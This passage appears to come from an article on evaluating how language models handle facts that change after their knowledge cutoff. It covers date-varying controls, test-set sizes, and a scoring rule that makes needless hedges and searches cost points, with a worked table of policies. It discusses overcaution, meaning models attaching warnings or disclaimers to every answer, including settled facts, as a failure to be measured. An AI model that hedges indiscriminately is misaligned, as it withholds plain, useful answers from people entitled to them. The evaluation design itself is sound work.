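The model's instructions should include the current date, and varying that date provides another test. For the program with three updates a year, the model's confidence that the last version it knows is still current should fall from about 78 per cent one month after its knowledge ends to 3 per cent after fourteen months. Its confidence about boiling points should not change. A model that simply hedges whenever it sees a recent year would hedge on both.

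Another control restores the missing information, as Li and Gu did with the payphone rate. When the prompt includes the official warning about the August scam, the model should describe the scam without hedging. If it still responds with a disclaimer about being unable to know of events after June, it has learned to repeat the disclaimer even when the prompt contains the information it needs.

The test questions should concern newer changes than the training questions do. A developer might train on changes from July to September and test on those from October and November, to see whether the model also abstains or searches when asked about changes it was not trained on. The test set also needs to be large. With 56 changed answers, as in the scores for Gemini 3 and the others, an abstention rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000, the margin is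 about 3 points.

### Making needless warnings cost something

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that the hedges models give unprompted predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. In its tests, 75 per cent of wrong answers had no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those without one.

A scoring rule can make a hedge mean something by giving it a smaller reward and a smaller penalty than a plain answer. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 9 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.5 if right and loses 1 if wrong, and abstaining earns 0. The expected scores, where p is again the chance of being right, are

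plain answer: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

hedged answer: 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

A model then scores best by abstaining when p is below 67 per cent, hedging between 67 and 94 per cent, and answering plainly above that. Each search loses the model 0.05 points, to discourage needless searching.

The next table applies this to the earlier example model, which correctly answers 98 of 100 settled questions and 30 of 100 questions about current threats. The assumptions are that searching raises the threat score to 90 and leaves the settled score unchanged, and that the model hedges the threat answers it has searched for.

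| Policy | Settled questions | Threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 80 | −600 | −520 |
| Add a warning to everything | 47 | −55 | −8 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer settled questions plainly, abstain on threats | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Search for everything | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Answer settled questions plainly, search for threats | 80 | 30 | 110 |

A model that warns on every question avoids the heavy losses of answering every question plainly, but it gives up 33 points on the settled questions and still loses points on the questions about new threats. The best policy distinguishes between the two kinds of question.

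The penalties are only illustrative. A wrong reassurance about a letter asking for bank details should lose closer to 399 points than 9, and hedging shouldn't reduce the penalty to 1. The scoring should also include a separate check for a safe next step, since "I don't know" and "I don't know, so ring the number on your old bill" would otherwise both score 0.

Developers need a fresh set of changed facts and recent threats to test each new model. They can reuse the settled facts and invented threats for longer, if these stay out of the training text. If a developer keeps using the August scam after a later model has learned about it, the test will penalise that model for giving the right answer.
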